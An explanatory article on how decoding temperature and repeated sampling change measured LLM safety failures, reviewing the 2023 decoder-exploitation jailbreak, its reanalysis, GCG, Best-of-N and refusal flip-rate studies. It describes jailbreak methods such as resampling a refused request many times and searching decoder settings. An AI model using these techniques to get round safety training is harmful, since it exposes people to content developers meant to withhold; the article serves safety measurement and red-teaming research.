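# How much unsafe model behaviour survives at temperature zero

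## How temperature works and what counts as a systematic failure

A large language model writes text one small piece at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every piece that could come next, and a separate rule, called the decoder, picks one. Most decoders pick partly at random, so the model may refuse a dangerous request on one run and give a usable answer on the next. Developers can remove this randomness by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the decoder always pick the most likely piece. Some unsafe answers then disappear because they depended on the decoder picking a less likely piece, while others are made up of the most likely pieces and return on every run.

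The difference matters for safety testing, where researchers typically send a model a fixed set of harmful or tricky prompts and count the bad responses. With one random response per prompt, the count combines answers the model almost always gives with answers it gives once in fifty tries. The difference also matters to anyone hoping to make a product safer by lowering the temperature. Doing so sometimes makes the product less safe, and whether it will can be worked out with fairly simple arithmetic.

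### From scores to a choice

The pieces are tokens: words, parts of words and punctuation marks. For each token in its vocabulary the model computes a raw score, or logit. Logits can be any size, positive or negative, so the decoder needs a way to turn them into probabilities. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) sets out the standard one, the softmax function, which takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the total, giving positive numbers that sum to one. Temperature, written T, enters as a divisor on every score. If zᵢ is the logit of token i, then

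P(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The name comes from physics: as *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) explains, the same parameter governs how random a system is in the Boltzmann distribution. *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?* (2024) cites Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski's work of 1985 for its role in models that sample, and gives 0 to 2 as the usual range today.

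At T = 1 the model's probabilities are unchanged. Any other value raises each probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose the model has only two options, refusing with probability 0.9 or complying with probability 0.1, so the odds of refusing are 9 to 1. At T = 0.5 the odds become 9 squared, or 81 to 1, which raises the probability of refusing to about 0.988. At T = 2 they become the square root of 9, or 3 to 1, which lowers it to 0.75. At T = 0.1 the odds are roughly 3.5 billion to 1.

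Temperature widens or narrows the gap between two tokens but never changes their order. As T falls towards zero, all the probability gathers on the top token, and the decoder ends up doing greedy decoding, which means repeatedly appending the most probable token to the text. T = 0 itself would mean dividing by zero, so software treats that setting as a request for greedy decoding. In exact arithmetic, the same prompt would then always produce the same text, but real machines round their numbers, so the output can still vary. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this variation from the deliberate randomness of sampling, and only sampling randomness is at issue here.

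Many decoders combine temperature with a cut-off that removes the least likely tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the most probable tokens, while nucleus sampling, also called top-p, keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose combined probability passes a threshold. In the example above, a nucleus threshold of 0.8 would rule out compliance at T = 1, because the probability of refusal alone already passes it. A failure rate therefore depends on the cut-offs as well as the temperature, so reporting only the temperature leaves out part of the decoder setting.

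Developers of some leading models no longer let users choose the temperature. Anthropic used to document a range from 0 to 1 for its Claude models, with 1 as the default. According to its *Migration guide*, Claude Opus 4.7 and later models return an error for any non-default value. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* page likewise lists 1.0 as the only value allowed for that model. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature parameter unless they set reasoning effort to "none", an option available on the smaller GPT-6.1 Terra but not on GPT-6 Astra. Users of the restricted models therefore cannot set the temperature to zero as a safety measure, and anyone outside these companies who wants to compare greedy and sampled responses has to use other models, such as those with public weights.

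### Why the greedy response can be unrepresentative

With two options, the greedy choice is also the majority choice under sampling, so it is about right to treat the greedy response as what the model really does and sampling as noise around it. With three or more options this can fail, because the most likely option can have a probability below one half.

Suppose a prompt asks for something harmful, and the first token determines whether the model complies. "Sure" has probability 0.40 and leads to compliance. Two refusal openings, "I" (as in "I can't help with that") and "Sorry", have probabilities 0.35 and 0.25. With greedy decoding, the model picks "Sure" and complies on every run, although 60% of responses sampled at T = 1 are refusals. Compliance rises as the temperature falls, from 40% at T = 1 to 46% at 0.5, 58% at 0.25, 79% at 0.1 and 100% at zero. At T = 2, it is 37%.

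The refusals lose because their probability is divided among different wordings. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, described the same problem in multiple-choice questions, where "computer" and "PC" compete for probability although they mean the same thing, and a correct answer can therefore score lower than a wrong one. If the model in the example above had a single stock refusal, greedy decoding would choose it, by 0.60 to 0.40. Other things equal, greedy decoding is riskier for a model that varies the wording of its refusals than for one that always uses the same phrase.

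Something close to the 0.40 example happens in practice. *SafeDecoding* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) examined the first-token probabilities of Vicuna-7B, an early open chat model, during an automated attack. "Sure" ranked first, but the refusal openings "I", "Sorry" and "As" were still among the candidates. The paper's defence therefore raises the probability of tokens that begin a refusal and lowers that of tokens that begin compliance. It does so only for the first few tokens, because the opening largely decides what follows. "Sure" had a dominant probability in this case, so the model would have complied most of the time under sampling too. The case doesn't show how often refusals add up to a majority.

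Over longer texts, greedy decoding can also miss the most probable response, because it picks the most probable token at each step. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives a four-token example in which the greedy path has probability 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.048, while another ordering of the same tokens, with a less likely second step, is more probable overall. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) gives a shorter example, with two-token responses built from the tokens a and b. The response "ab" has probability 0.40, "ba" and "bb" have 0.25 each, and "aa" has zero. (The figures sum to 0.90, but rescaling them would not change their order.) Responses starting with b have a total probability of 0.50, against 0.40 for those starting with a, so greedy decoding starts with b and ends with a response of probability 0.25 instead of "ab". *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time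 Sharpening LLMs* (2026) explains that temperature rescales each next-token choice independently, without accounting for how that choice affects the likelihood of later tokens.

If "ab" is a stock refusal and "ba" and "bb" are two ways of complying, the most probable single text is a refusal, but compliance is the more common behaviour, with a probability of 0.50 against 0.40 for refusal. The greedy text complies, so it matches the more common behaviour but isn't the most probable text. In the "Sure" example, greedy decoding found the most probable opening but missed the more common behaviour. The greedy response, the most probable response and the most common behaviour are therefore three different things.

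Searching for the most probable response instead would probably not help much. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024) compares the problem to flipping a slightly biased coin that lands heads 51% of the time. The most probable outcome of 100 flips is 100 heads, but nobody will ever see it. Long texts behave similarly. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that ranking first at every step gives a text almost no advantage over many steps, because the probabilities multiply. If each token on a path had probability 0.9, the chance of drawing exactly that path would be about one in 38,000 after 100 tokens. A model refuses reliably under sampling because a vast number of slightly different texts all amount to a refusal. Safety therefore depends on the combined probability of such groups of texts, and a single text, however highly ranked, is weak evidence about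 it.

### Failure probability

Here, p is the probability that one sampled response to a given prompt, at a given temperature, is judged unsafe. The judge may be a person, another model or a fixed rule. The value of p depends on the prompt and the temperature.

A systematic failure is a prompt whose greedy response is unsafe. A sampling-dependent failure is a prompt whose greedy response is safe but whose p is above zero. The prompt with "Sure" at 0.40 is therefore a systematic failure with p = 0.4, and the prompt with refusal at 0.9 is a sampling-dependent failure with p = 0.1. Because "systematic" refers only to behaviour at temperature zero, a systematic failure may well produce unsafe responses in only a minority of samples.

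The softmax gives every token some probability, however small, so without cut-offs hardly any prompt has a p of exactly zero. In practice, "above zero" has to mean large enough for a failure to show up in a feasible number of draws, and "p = 0" means that nobody would ever see one.

The best evidence on how such a probability changes with temperature comes from work on correct answers. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz, 2026) tested four models on programming, mathematics and questions about what characters in a story believe, typically drawing 1,500 responses per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. At temperature zero, leaving hardware noise aside, the chance of a correct answer can only be 0 or 1. Nearly all the curves either started at 1 and declined as the temperature rose, or started at 0, climbed to a single peak and then declined. The second kind often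 peaked very close to temperature zero, which means that the greedy answer was wrong but a little randomness made the model right much of the time.

A near-tie between two tokens is enough to produce such a jump. If the wrong token has probability 0.45 and the right one 0.44, greedy decoding is wrong every time, while at T = 0.1 the right token gets about 44% of the draws. If the wrong token leads to an unsafe answer, the failure is systematic at temperature zero but happens only about half the time at a slightly higher temperature. Orly and colleagues did not grade safety, so it remains unknown how common this pattern is among unsafe answers. The failure rate for a prompt at temperature zero must still be 0 or 1, whatever is being graded.

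Safety tests provide direct evidence of sampling-dependent failures, which greedy decoding hides. *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* (2026) compares greedy decoding with BOA, a method that gives each prompt a graded safety score instead of a single safe-or-unsafe label. On a benchmark of 72 prompts and four models, BOA found unsafe runs on some prompts that were labelled safe under greedy decoding, including prompts given to Qwen2.5 32B, a mid-sized open model.

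How much a given p matters depends on how many times someone tries. If each response fails with probability p, and the draws are independent, the chance that k responses are all safe is (1−p)^k. The chance that at least one is unsafe is therefore

1 − (1−p)^k

Orly and colleagues use the same formula for the chance that at least one of several answers is correct, known as pass@k. They define a question's hardness as the number of attempts that brings this chance to about 63%, which equals −1/ln(1−p). When p is the chance of a harmful response, a prompt with p = 0.1 takes about 9.5 attempts to reach 63%, and one with p = 0.01 takes about 100. If the temperature changes between attempts, the chance that every response is safe is the product of the chances of a safe response at each attempt's temperature.

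### A worked set of 100 prompts

The table illustrates these ideas with an invented test set of 100 prompts of three kinds. The last column gives the expected number of unsafe responses if the tester draws one response to each prompt at T = 1.

| Number of prompts | Failure probability p at T = 1 | Greedy response | Expected unsafe responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.9 | unsafe | 4.5 |
| 20 | 0.1 | safe | 2.0 |
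| 75 | 0 | safe | 0 |

Five prompts fail at temperature zero, so the greedy failure rate is 5%. The single-sample failure rate, the average of p over the prompts, is (4.5 + 2.0)/100, or 6.5%. If the tester draws ten responses to each prompt and counts a prompt as failed when any of them is unsafe, the five systematic failures are practically certain to show up. Each of the other twenty shows up with probability 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, which adds about 13 prompts and brings the any-of-10 failure rate to about 18%. With more draws, this rate approaches 25%, the share of prompts that can fail.

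Only about 1.7% of prompts give unsafe responses all ten times. Even a prompt with p = 0.9 has just a 35% chance of failing ten times in a row, so a test that counts a failure as systematic only if it occurs in every sample would miss about two thirds of such prompts. Sampling alone also can't show whether a prompt with p = 0.4 fails under greedy decoding. The "Sure" prompt does, but another may not, so the tester has to run the greedy response.

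The surviving share is the fraction of unsafe sampled responses that fall on prompts whose greedy response is also unsafe. Here it is 4.5/6.5, or 69%. It is easy to confuse with the fraction of the failure rate that remains at temperature zero, which is 5/6.5, or 77%. Temperature zero removes the 2.0 expected failures on the twenty prompts with p = 0.1, but it also makes failure certain on the five prompts with p = 0.9. This adds 0.5 expected failures, which the second fraction includes and the surviving share does not.

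An average failure rate of 6.5% could also come from very different sets of prompts. If every prompt had p = 0.065 and a safe greedy response, the greedy failure rate and the surviving share would both be zero, while the any-of-10 rate would be 49%. If instead 6.5% of the prompts failed every time and the rest never did, the greedy, single-sample and any-of-10 rates would all be 6.5%, and the surviving share would be 100%. It is therefore a mistake to put an average failure rate into the any-of-k formula. For the mixed set in the table, doing so gives 49%, but the true figure is 18%.

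These sets differ in where the variation lies. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) splits the variance of a test score into the sum of two parts: variation between prompts, because some are harder than others, and variation within a prompt, because the model's responses to it differ. For the 100 prompts, the first part is the variance of p, about 0.038, and the second is the average of p(1−p), about 0.023. Drawing ten responses per prompt cuts the second part to a tenth and leaves the first unchanged, so the total falls by only about a third. After that, estimating the average more precisely requires more prompts.

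Miller advises against using temperature zero to remove the second part, because doing so can shift the average score and increase the variance between prompts. On a true-or-false question, temperature zero rounds each prompt's probability of a correct answer to 0 or 1. If those probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, the average score at T = 1 is 2/3. At temperature zero, every prompt above one half scores 1 and every other prompt scores 0, so the average rises to 3/4 and the variance between prompts rises from 1/27 to 3/16. In the worked set, the average falls from 6.5% to 5% and the variance between prompts rises from 0.038 to about 0.048. Miller makes an exception for tests meant to study the model at the new temperature, so a company that runs its product at temperature zero should test it there.

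Joshi and colleagues go further and argue that deterministic runs systematically underestimate rare but dangerous behaviour. This is true of the any-of-k rate once k is large enough. The greedy text always has some chance of being sampled, so every prompt that fails greedily will eventually fail under sampling too, and sampling-dependent failures add to the total. The claim does not hold in general for a product that gives one response to each request. If the five systematic failures in the table had p = 0.4, like the "Sure" prompt, the single-sample failure rate would drop to 4%, half of it on those five prompts, while the greedy rate would stay at 5%. Switching to temperature zero would then make the product less safe, even though it would eliminate every sampling-dependent failure.

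## The study of 49 decoding settings and its 2025 reanalysis

The claim that changing decoder settings can undo a model's safety training goes back to *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation* (Huang, Gupta and colleagues, 2023). A jailbreak is any technique for getting a model to answer a request its developers trained it to refuse. Most jailbreaks alter the request, but Huang and colleagues left it unchanged and varied how the decoder picked tokens. Across 11 open models from the Llama 2, Vicuna, Falcon and MPT families, they reported raising the rate of harmful answers from 0% to more than 95%.

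Those models are more than three years old, so the percentages are poor evidence about current products. But the same counting method is still common, and according to a later reanalysis, it mixes the effect of changing the decoder setting with the effect of asking many times.

### 392 responses against one

The 49 settings varied one parameter at a time. *Control Large Language Models via Divide and Conquer* (2024), which reused the grid for a different task, lists 20 temperatures from 0.05 to 1, nine top-k cut-offs from 1 to 500 and 20 top-p thresholds from 0.05 to 1. A few of these are ordinary settings, such as top-k with k = 1, which is greedy decoding, and top-p with a threshold of 1, which removes no tokens.

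Huang and colleagues compiled MaliciousInstruct, a set of 100 harmful questions, and drew eight responses to each question under every setting, or 392 per question. For each question, a scoring model picked the response with the highest harm score, and the attack counted as a success if a separate classifier labelled that response harmful. On Llama 2 13B Chat, the success rate was 89%, compared with 31% for Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a rival method that searches for a string of characters to add to the request. Huang and colleagues concluded that their attack was more effective.

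Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, objected that the two percentages measure different things. For each question, GCG ran for 500 steps, and the experimenters then drew a single response, under one fixed setting, using the final string. The 31% is therefore a single-response rate, while the 89% is close to an any-of-392 rate. (It is slightly lower than a true any-of-392 rate, because the scoring model can pick a response that the classifier rejects when another would have passed. In their own runs, Chouldechova and colleagues found that this step made only a modest difference.)

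By the any-of-k formula, a prompt with p = 0.01 produces at least one unsafe response in 392 draws with probability 0.98. A model that gave a harmful answer to every question one time in a hundred would therefore score 98% if any harmful answer in 392 draws counted, and 1% if only one draw were scored. Even at p = 0.002, the probability of at least one unsafe response in 392 draws is slightly above one half. Chouldechova and colleagues liken the comparison to a clinical trial that compares two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one. They suggest that a fairer comparison would have counted GCG as successful if any of 392 strings from its 500 steps had worked.

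Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, made a similar comparison on newer models. Drawing 50 responses instead of one after GCG's search for a better prompt raised its success rate from 37% to 79% on Llama 3.1 8B, and from 4% to 52% on a version of Llama 2 7B with extra safety training. Resampling the unmodified request on Llama 3.1 8B had a success rate of 46% with 50 responses and 65% with 1,000. GCG was therefore more successful than plain resampling on this model when both used 50 responses, the opposite of the 2023 ranking.

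Comparing equal numbers of responses leaves out the computation GCG uses to search for its string, however. Beyer and colleagues estimate that one GCG step takes about as much computation as sampling 92 responses, so the 250 steps in this test took as much as sampling about 23,000. GCG also needs the model's weights, because its search uses gradients. An attacker who has the weights needs fewer sampled responses with GCG, but one with limited computing power might do better by repeating the request.

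### What the setting itself contributes

Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama 2 7B Chat and 13B Chat with the same 100 questions to separate the effect of the setting from the effect of the number of draws. They drew 49 responses to each question under each of the 49 settings, or 2,401 responses per question for each model, and added temperatures of 1.5 and 2.0. This gave every setting both a single-sample failure rate and an any-of-49 rate.

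On the 13B model, the single-sample rate stayed near 0.2 under all settings except the highest temperatures. The any-of-49 rate rose with temperature and as the top-k and top-p cut-offs let in more tokens. Because the grid includes greedy decoding, the flat single-sample rate implies that roughly 20 of the 100 questions were systematic failures, and that sampling at ordinary temperatures made the model no more likely to give a harmful answer on any one try. The replication partly contradicts Huang and colleagues, who had said that some decoding strategies make models more vulnerable and were referring to single responses.

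The distribution of p across questions explains this. Under greedy decoding, each question has a p of 0 or 1. As the temperature rises, p falls for many of the questions that failed every time and rises from practically zero to a small positive value for many others, so the changes roughly cancel in the average. An invented set of 100 prompts shows how much this can matter to someone who keeps trying.

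| Decoding | p for 20 prompts | p for the other 80 | Single-sample rate | Any-of-49 rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 20% | 20% |
| Sampled | 0.8 | 0.05 | 20% | about 94% |

The chance of at least one failure in 49 draws rises steeply when p is small and then levels off. Raising p from 0 to 0.05 increases that chance from zero to 92%, but lowering p from 1 to 0.8 leaves it at practically 100%. For a given average p, the rate of at least one failure in 49 draws is lowest when every p is 0 or 1, as it is under greedy decoding.

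In the sampled row, 16 of the 20 expected unsafe responses fall on prompts that also fail under greedy decoding, so the surviving share is 80%. Setting the temperature to zero would remove the other four but add four on the prompts that fail under greedy decoding, because those would then fail every time. The expected total would therefore stay at 20 for a product that answers each request once. For a user who can try each prompt 49 times, the share of prompts that yield at least one unsafe response would drop from 94% to 20%.

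How far the flat average holds for other models is less clear. Even in the replication, the smaller 7B model showed a more marked rise in its single-sample rate as the temperature went up. Other studies mostly report small effects:

- *Code Red!* (2025), a study of harmful programming requests, used an automatic search to find the temperature, cut-offs and repetition penalty that made each of ten models most harmful. After ten rounds per model, harmfulness had barely moved from where it started.
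- *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (2026) found that attack success rose with temperature on most models. Its example of a fragile model, Qwen2.5-32B, went from 87.4% under greedy decoding to 90.1% at T = 1. Another model peaked at T = 0.5 and then partly recovered.
- Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, tested nine models at six temperatures from 0 to 1. In vulnerable models their measure of unstable verdicts reached 53% at T = 1, even where the average attack success rate changed only modestly.

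The clearest exception is *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026), which tested two reasoning models after extra safety training. On a benchmark of jailbreak prompts, attack success rose markedly at temperatures above 0.8. A single-sample rate that stays flat across temperatures is common, and Prasad and Pal's result fits the pattern in the table, but a developer can't assume a new model will show it.

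### Asking again as a baseline

If repeated draws account for so much of the effect, then repetition is itself a jailbreak, and a more elaborate method is only of interest if it works better. Chouldechova and colleagues applied this standard to a large comparison by Chu and colleagues, who had tested 17 jailbreak methods on eight models. Chu and colleagues counted a method as successful on a request if any of about 50 attempts worked, but gave the unmodified requests only one attempt each. On that basis, Llama 2 7B Chat had a baseline of 31%.

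Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B Chat (an appendix mentions the 13B model) and sampled 50 responses to each at temperature 2.0. At least one response counted as harmful for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 methods had scored 88% on this model, and most had scored below 60%. The two teams used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they give little reason to think that most of the 17 methods work better than repeating the request.

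The 83% is weaker as evidence of danger, because many of the 160 requests are not harmful. One, for example, asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests on political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues found only one whose answer would clearly break the OpenAI policy the requests were meant to test.

The temperature is a further problem because text sampled at 2.0 is often incoherent. Beyer and colleagues drew 1,000 responses per request from Llama 3.1 8B and scored them with a judge designed to avoid false alarms. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer peaked near T = 1 and dropped sharply above it, as the responses became incoherent. The classifier behind the 83% came from the 2023 study, where it had labelled some responses harmful that contained only a placeholder or an end-of-text marker. Huang and colleagues filtered those out, but the classifier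 may still have labelled other kinds of garbled text harmful at T = 2.

A more ordinary setting gives a better test. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 unmodified harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat at a temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a popular program for running open models. With one response per request, three different judges each found no successes at all. With 100 responses per request, the any-of-100 rate depended heavily on the judge:

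| How the response was judged | Requests with at least one success in 100 |
|---|---|
| No listed refusal phrase in the response | 100% |
| Classifier from the 2023 study | 80% |
| Language model scoring how specific and convincing the answer is | 50% |
| Informal reading by a person | about 42% |

Much of the spread comes from incoherent responses that contained words from the request, and from judge errors, which have more chances to occur as the number of draws grows. Even the lowest figure, obtained without raising the temperature, is well above zero. It is also compatible with a single-response rate of 0 out of 50. If every request had p = 0.01, all 50 first responses would be safe 61% of the time, yet about 63% of the requests would fail at least once in 100 draws. Nguyen and colleagues leave open whether the extra successes reveal behaviour that safety training only made rare, or whether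 some are a by-product of sampling so many texts. They take the agreement between the strictest judge and the human reader as a hint that the first explanation matters.

### When two attack success rates can be compared

An attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that a judge counts as fulfilled, and the 2023 comparison went wrong because that definition leaves so much unspecified. Chouldechova and colleagues treat each reported rate as an estimate of an underlying quantity. To define that quantity, a researcher has to state what counts as success, what wider population of requests the test prompts represent, what the attacker may do, and how the results of several attempts combine into one verdict per request. Comparing two rates is then meaningful if it makes sense to compare the underlying quantities, which the paper calls conceptual coherence, and if the rates measure those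 quantities accurately, which it calls measurement validity.

The figures of 89% and 31% measure different quantities, so they cannot be compared directly, and more prompts or narrower error bars would not have changed that. Shared terms can hide this kind of mismatch. For example, some papers use "Top-1" for the share of requests on which at least one variant of an attack works, while others use it for the success rate of the single best variant.

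In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) tested 36 variants of one attack on Mistral-7B, using the same 100 requests for each variant and drawing one response per request. The best variant succeeded on 81% of the requests and the average variant on 16%, while at least one variant succeeded on every request. They conclude that different variants expose different weaknesses, which is probably part of the explanation. But each request also got 36 responses, and if the decoder samples, some of the gap would appear even if all the variants were identical. Chouldechova and colleagues could separate the two effects because they sampled repeatedly under each setting.

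Rankings of attacks can also depend on the number of attempts. On Vicuna, Nguyen and colleagues found that a method of rewording the request beat one that wraps it in a fictional story by 64% to 32%, but the first was allowed up to 25 responses and the second only one. When they allowed both methods at most five responses, the fictional story did better, by 66% to 16%. They had also cut the rewording method from five parallel searches to one, so the number of responses doesn't explain the whole reversal. They advise giving the unmodified request as many attempts as the attack gets, and also reporting its single-attempt rate.

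Which of two models appears safer can also depend on the number of responses. After a GCG attack, Beyer and colleagues found Gemma 3 1B safer than Llama 3.1 8B when judged on one response, with attack success rates of 20% and 37%, but less safe when judged on 50, with rates of 87% and 79%.

Measurements can be invalid even when everyone counts attempts in the same way. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two models that each give an unsafe answer half the time, and a judge that is right about 80% of the responses from both. The measured unsafe rates are nevertheless 46% and 60%. Their figures imply that the judge catches 76% of the first model's unsafe answers and wrongly flags 16% of its safe ones, while for the second model it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%. Because overall accuracy hides this difference, they recommend reporting a judge's error rates separately for each model and each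 attack.

The same conditions apply to claims about temperature. Comparing a greedy failure rate with an any-of-k rate from sampled responses changes both the decoder and the number of useful attempts. A fair comparison holds the number of attempts fixed. Apart from hardware noise, asking k times under greedy decoding produces the same response k times, so the any-of-k rate at temperature zero equals the greedy rate. Comparisons at one attempt and at many attempts are both sound, but they apply to different users. On the 13B model, greedy decoding has no safety advantage when a user asks once, and its advantage grows with the number of attempts.

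### What is left of the 2023 claim

Huang and colleagues correctly found that a model can refuse a request under greedy decoding and still answer it for someone who samples enough times. But at least for Llama 2 13B Chat, they were wrong to conclude that the decoder settings made each response more dangerous. The settings do affect the any-of-k rate, which is the relevant measure for an attacker who can retry, because a moderate temperature gives many more prompts a nonzero chance of a harmful response. Using this rate assumes that the attacker can recognise a harmful response among hundreds of refusals, as the scoring model did in the 2023 study. That assumption is reasonable for a threatening letter but less so for technical instructions, where a novice may not be able to tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one.

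Anyone who downloads an open model can choose any temperature and draw as many responses as their hardware allows, while companies that host their own models can restrict both. Anthropic now also restricts the temperature for Claude Haiku 5.5, according to its *Release notes* (2026). Fixing the temperature prevents users from searching over the 49 settings, but if the fixed setting involves sampling, they can still repeat a request. It may also do little to hinder an attacker. On Llama 3.1 8B, Beyer and colleagues found the highest any-of-1,000 rate near T = 1, which is already a common default, so raising the temperature further would not have helped. Limiting repeated requests would address retries more directly.

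If a host fixed the temperature at zero, retrying an identical request would be useless, but retrying with altered wording could still work. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend an existing attack, Best-of-N, as a stronger baseline than plain resampling. It makes a small random change to the wording on each attempt. Each altered request has its own greedy response, so an attacker can get varied answers even at temperature zero.

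## Refusals to 876 harmful requests under 20 settings

On Llama 2 13B Chat, raising the temperature barely changed the average failure rate but made some questions safer and others riskier. The flip rate, the share of prompts whose safety verdict changes between runs, measures these changes. The idea comes from research on compressing models to save memory. According to *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), Dutta and colleagues introduced the term "flips" for answers that change after compression even though overall accuracy does not.

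Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured flips in refusals. Four small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B) answered 876 harmful requests at temperatures of 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1, with five random seeds at each temperature. A seed is the starting number for the decoder's random draws, so a new seed normally means a new response. This gave 20 responses to each request from each model, or 70,080 in total. The requests came from two standard collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, and Larsen added no jailbreaks. The top-k and top-p cut-offs were off, so temperature was the only decoder setting that varied.

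Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance (a hedged answer with warnings) or full compliance. A prompt counted as flipped if its 20 labels were not all the same. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts flipped.

### Flip rates at a fixed temperature

Part of that range comes from mixing temperatures. Larsen also compared the five responses at each temperature separately. Averaged over the four models, 7.8% of prompts flipped at temperature zero and 19.4% at temperature one.

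The paper's second measure, the Safety Stability Index, is 1 when all of a prompt's responses get the same label and falls as the labels diverge. Its average dropped from 0.977 at temperature zero to 0.942 at temperature 1. Larsen calls a prompt unstable if its index over all 20 responses is below 0.8. By this definition, 6.7% of prompts were unstable for Gemma 3 and 12.0% for Qwen 2.5. Larsen admits that the threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and raising it to 0.9 gives 9.1% and 18.9%.

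A flip rate also depends on how many responses the tester draws. If a response is unsafe with probability p, and there are only two possible verdicts, the chance that n independent responses do not all get the same verdict is

1 − pⁿ − (1−p)ⁿ

For a prompt with p = 0.05, the chance of a flip is about 10% with two responses, 23% with five and 64% with twenty. Larsen's flip rate of 18% to 28% over 20 responses therefore cannot be compared with the 19.4% over five, and neither can be compared with a rate from a study that ran each prompt twice.

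The formula gives the same flip rate for p = 0.05 and p = 0.95, so it doesn't distinguish a prompt that the model nearly always refuses from one that it nearly always answers. A prompt that the model answers every time has a flip rate of zero, so a low flip rate is reassuring only if the consistent verdict is "safe".

Larsen found that prompts with more compliance were less stable, with rank correlations between −0.47 and −0.70, and took this to mean that models respond inconsistently to borderline requests. That may be true, but some of the correlation is arithmetic. The judge labelled about 80% of the responses from Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 as refusals, so many prompts must have had little or no compliance. A prompt with no responses labelled as compliance can flip only between refusal and partial compliance, and its labels would become less uniform as compliance rose from zero to about half.

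### Partial answers and copyright

Most of Larsen's flips were milder than a switch from refusal on one run to full instructions on the next. With three labels (refusal, partial compliance and full compliance), 24.9% of prompts flipped. Counting partial compliance as full compliance lowered this to 17.8%, and counting it as refusal lowered it to 11.4%.

The three figures are enough to work out which labels were involved. A prompt that received only refusals and partial answers no longer flips once partial answers count as refusals. A prompt that received only partial and full answers no longer flips once partial answers count as compliance. Subtraction gives the size of each group:

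| Labels among a prompt's responses | Share of prompts |
|---|---|
| Refusal and partial compliance only | 24.9 − 11.4 = 13.5% |
| Partial and full compliance only | 24.9 − 17.8 = 7.1% |
| At least one refusal and at least one full compliance | 24.9 − 13.5 − 7.1 = 4.3% |

Only about one flipped prompt in six received both an outright refusal and a full answer. That is far fewer than one would expect from the headline figure, but still a lot for a model that millions of people might use. If only full answers count as harmful, the flip rate is 11.4%.

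The flips were also concentrated in requests to reproduce copyrighted text, such as song lyrics. Responses to these requests can be hard to label. A model may agree to recite a song but invent most of the words, so that it has neither refused nor reproduced the song. A test set with fewer copyright requests would probably have a lower flip rate, so it would be a mistake to apply Larsen's percentages to other requests, such as those about weapons.

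### Flips that come from the judge

Under greedy decoding, the flip rate was between 5% and 12%, depending on the model. It should be zero, because there are no random draws for the seed to affect and all five responses should be identical. Rounding differences in the hardware can change the text, and the judge can give the same text different labels.

To separate the judge's inconsistency from variation in the responses, Larsen looked for prompts whose five greedy responses were byte-for-byte identical. Llama 3.1 gave identical responses to 643 prompts (73.4%) and Qwen 2.5 to 154 (17.6%). Any disagreement between labels on identical texts must come from the judge. The judge gave mixed labels on one of Llama's 643 prompts and nine of Qwen's 154 (5.8%).

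Qwen 2.5 had 81 flips at temperature zero, so at least a ninth of them were not caused by the model. If the judge was equally inconsistent on the other 722 prompts, its noise alone could account for about 51 of the 81. Larsen could not run the check on Qwen 3 or Gemma 3.

Larsen had left the judge at its default temperature of 1, which probably contributed to the problem. Setting the temperature to zero would make the judge's verdicts more repeatable, but they could still be wrong or depend on irrelevant details. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) reworded the judges' grading instructions without changing their meaning. On clear-cut items, the rewording flipped an additional 2.7% of verdicts for GPT-5.4-mini, 3.3% for Claude Haiku, 3.7% for DeepSeek and 6.5% for Gemini. If unreadable verdicts count as flips, Gemini's figure is 21.5%.

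The choice of judge also affects the results. Larsen had a second model, Llama 3.1 70B, label the responses from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5. The two judges agreed on 89.1% of the labels, but Claude Haiku labelled 8.3% of the responses as full compliance and the Llama judge 5.6%. When Larsen kept only the responses on which the judges agreed, the flip rate for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. Larsen warns against treating this drop as a measure of judge noise, because the filter may also remove responses that really are borderline. It also leaves some prompts with fewer than 20 responses, and so fewer chances to flip.

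One way to deal with the noise is to measure it and report only what exceeds it. *Sirius-Tiamat* describes how Blagojevich and Sunderland did this for compression, by comparing its effect with the flips caused by restarting the software or changing how it grouped requests. Applying this to Larsen's averages leaves 19.4 − 7.8 = 11.6 percentage points as the effect of sampling at T = 1. The figure is rough, because sampling may also produce more borderline responses, on which the judge is less reliable.

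### What 98.7% agreement measures

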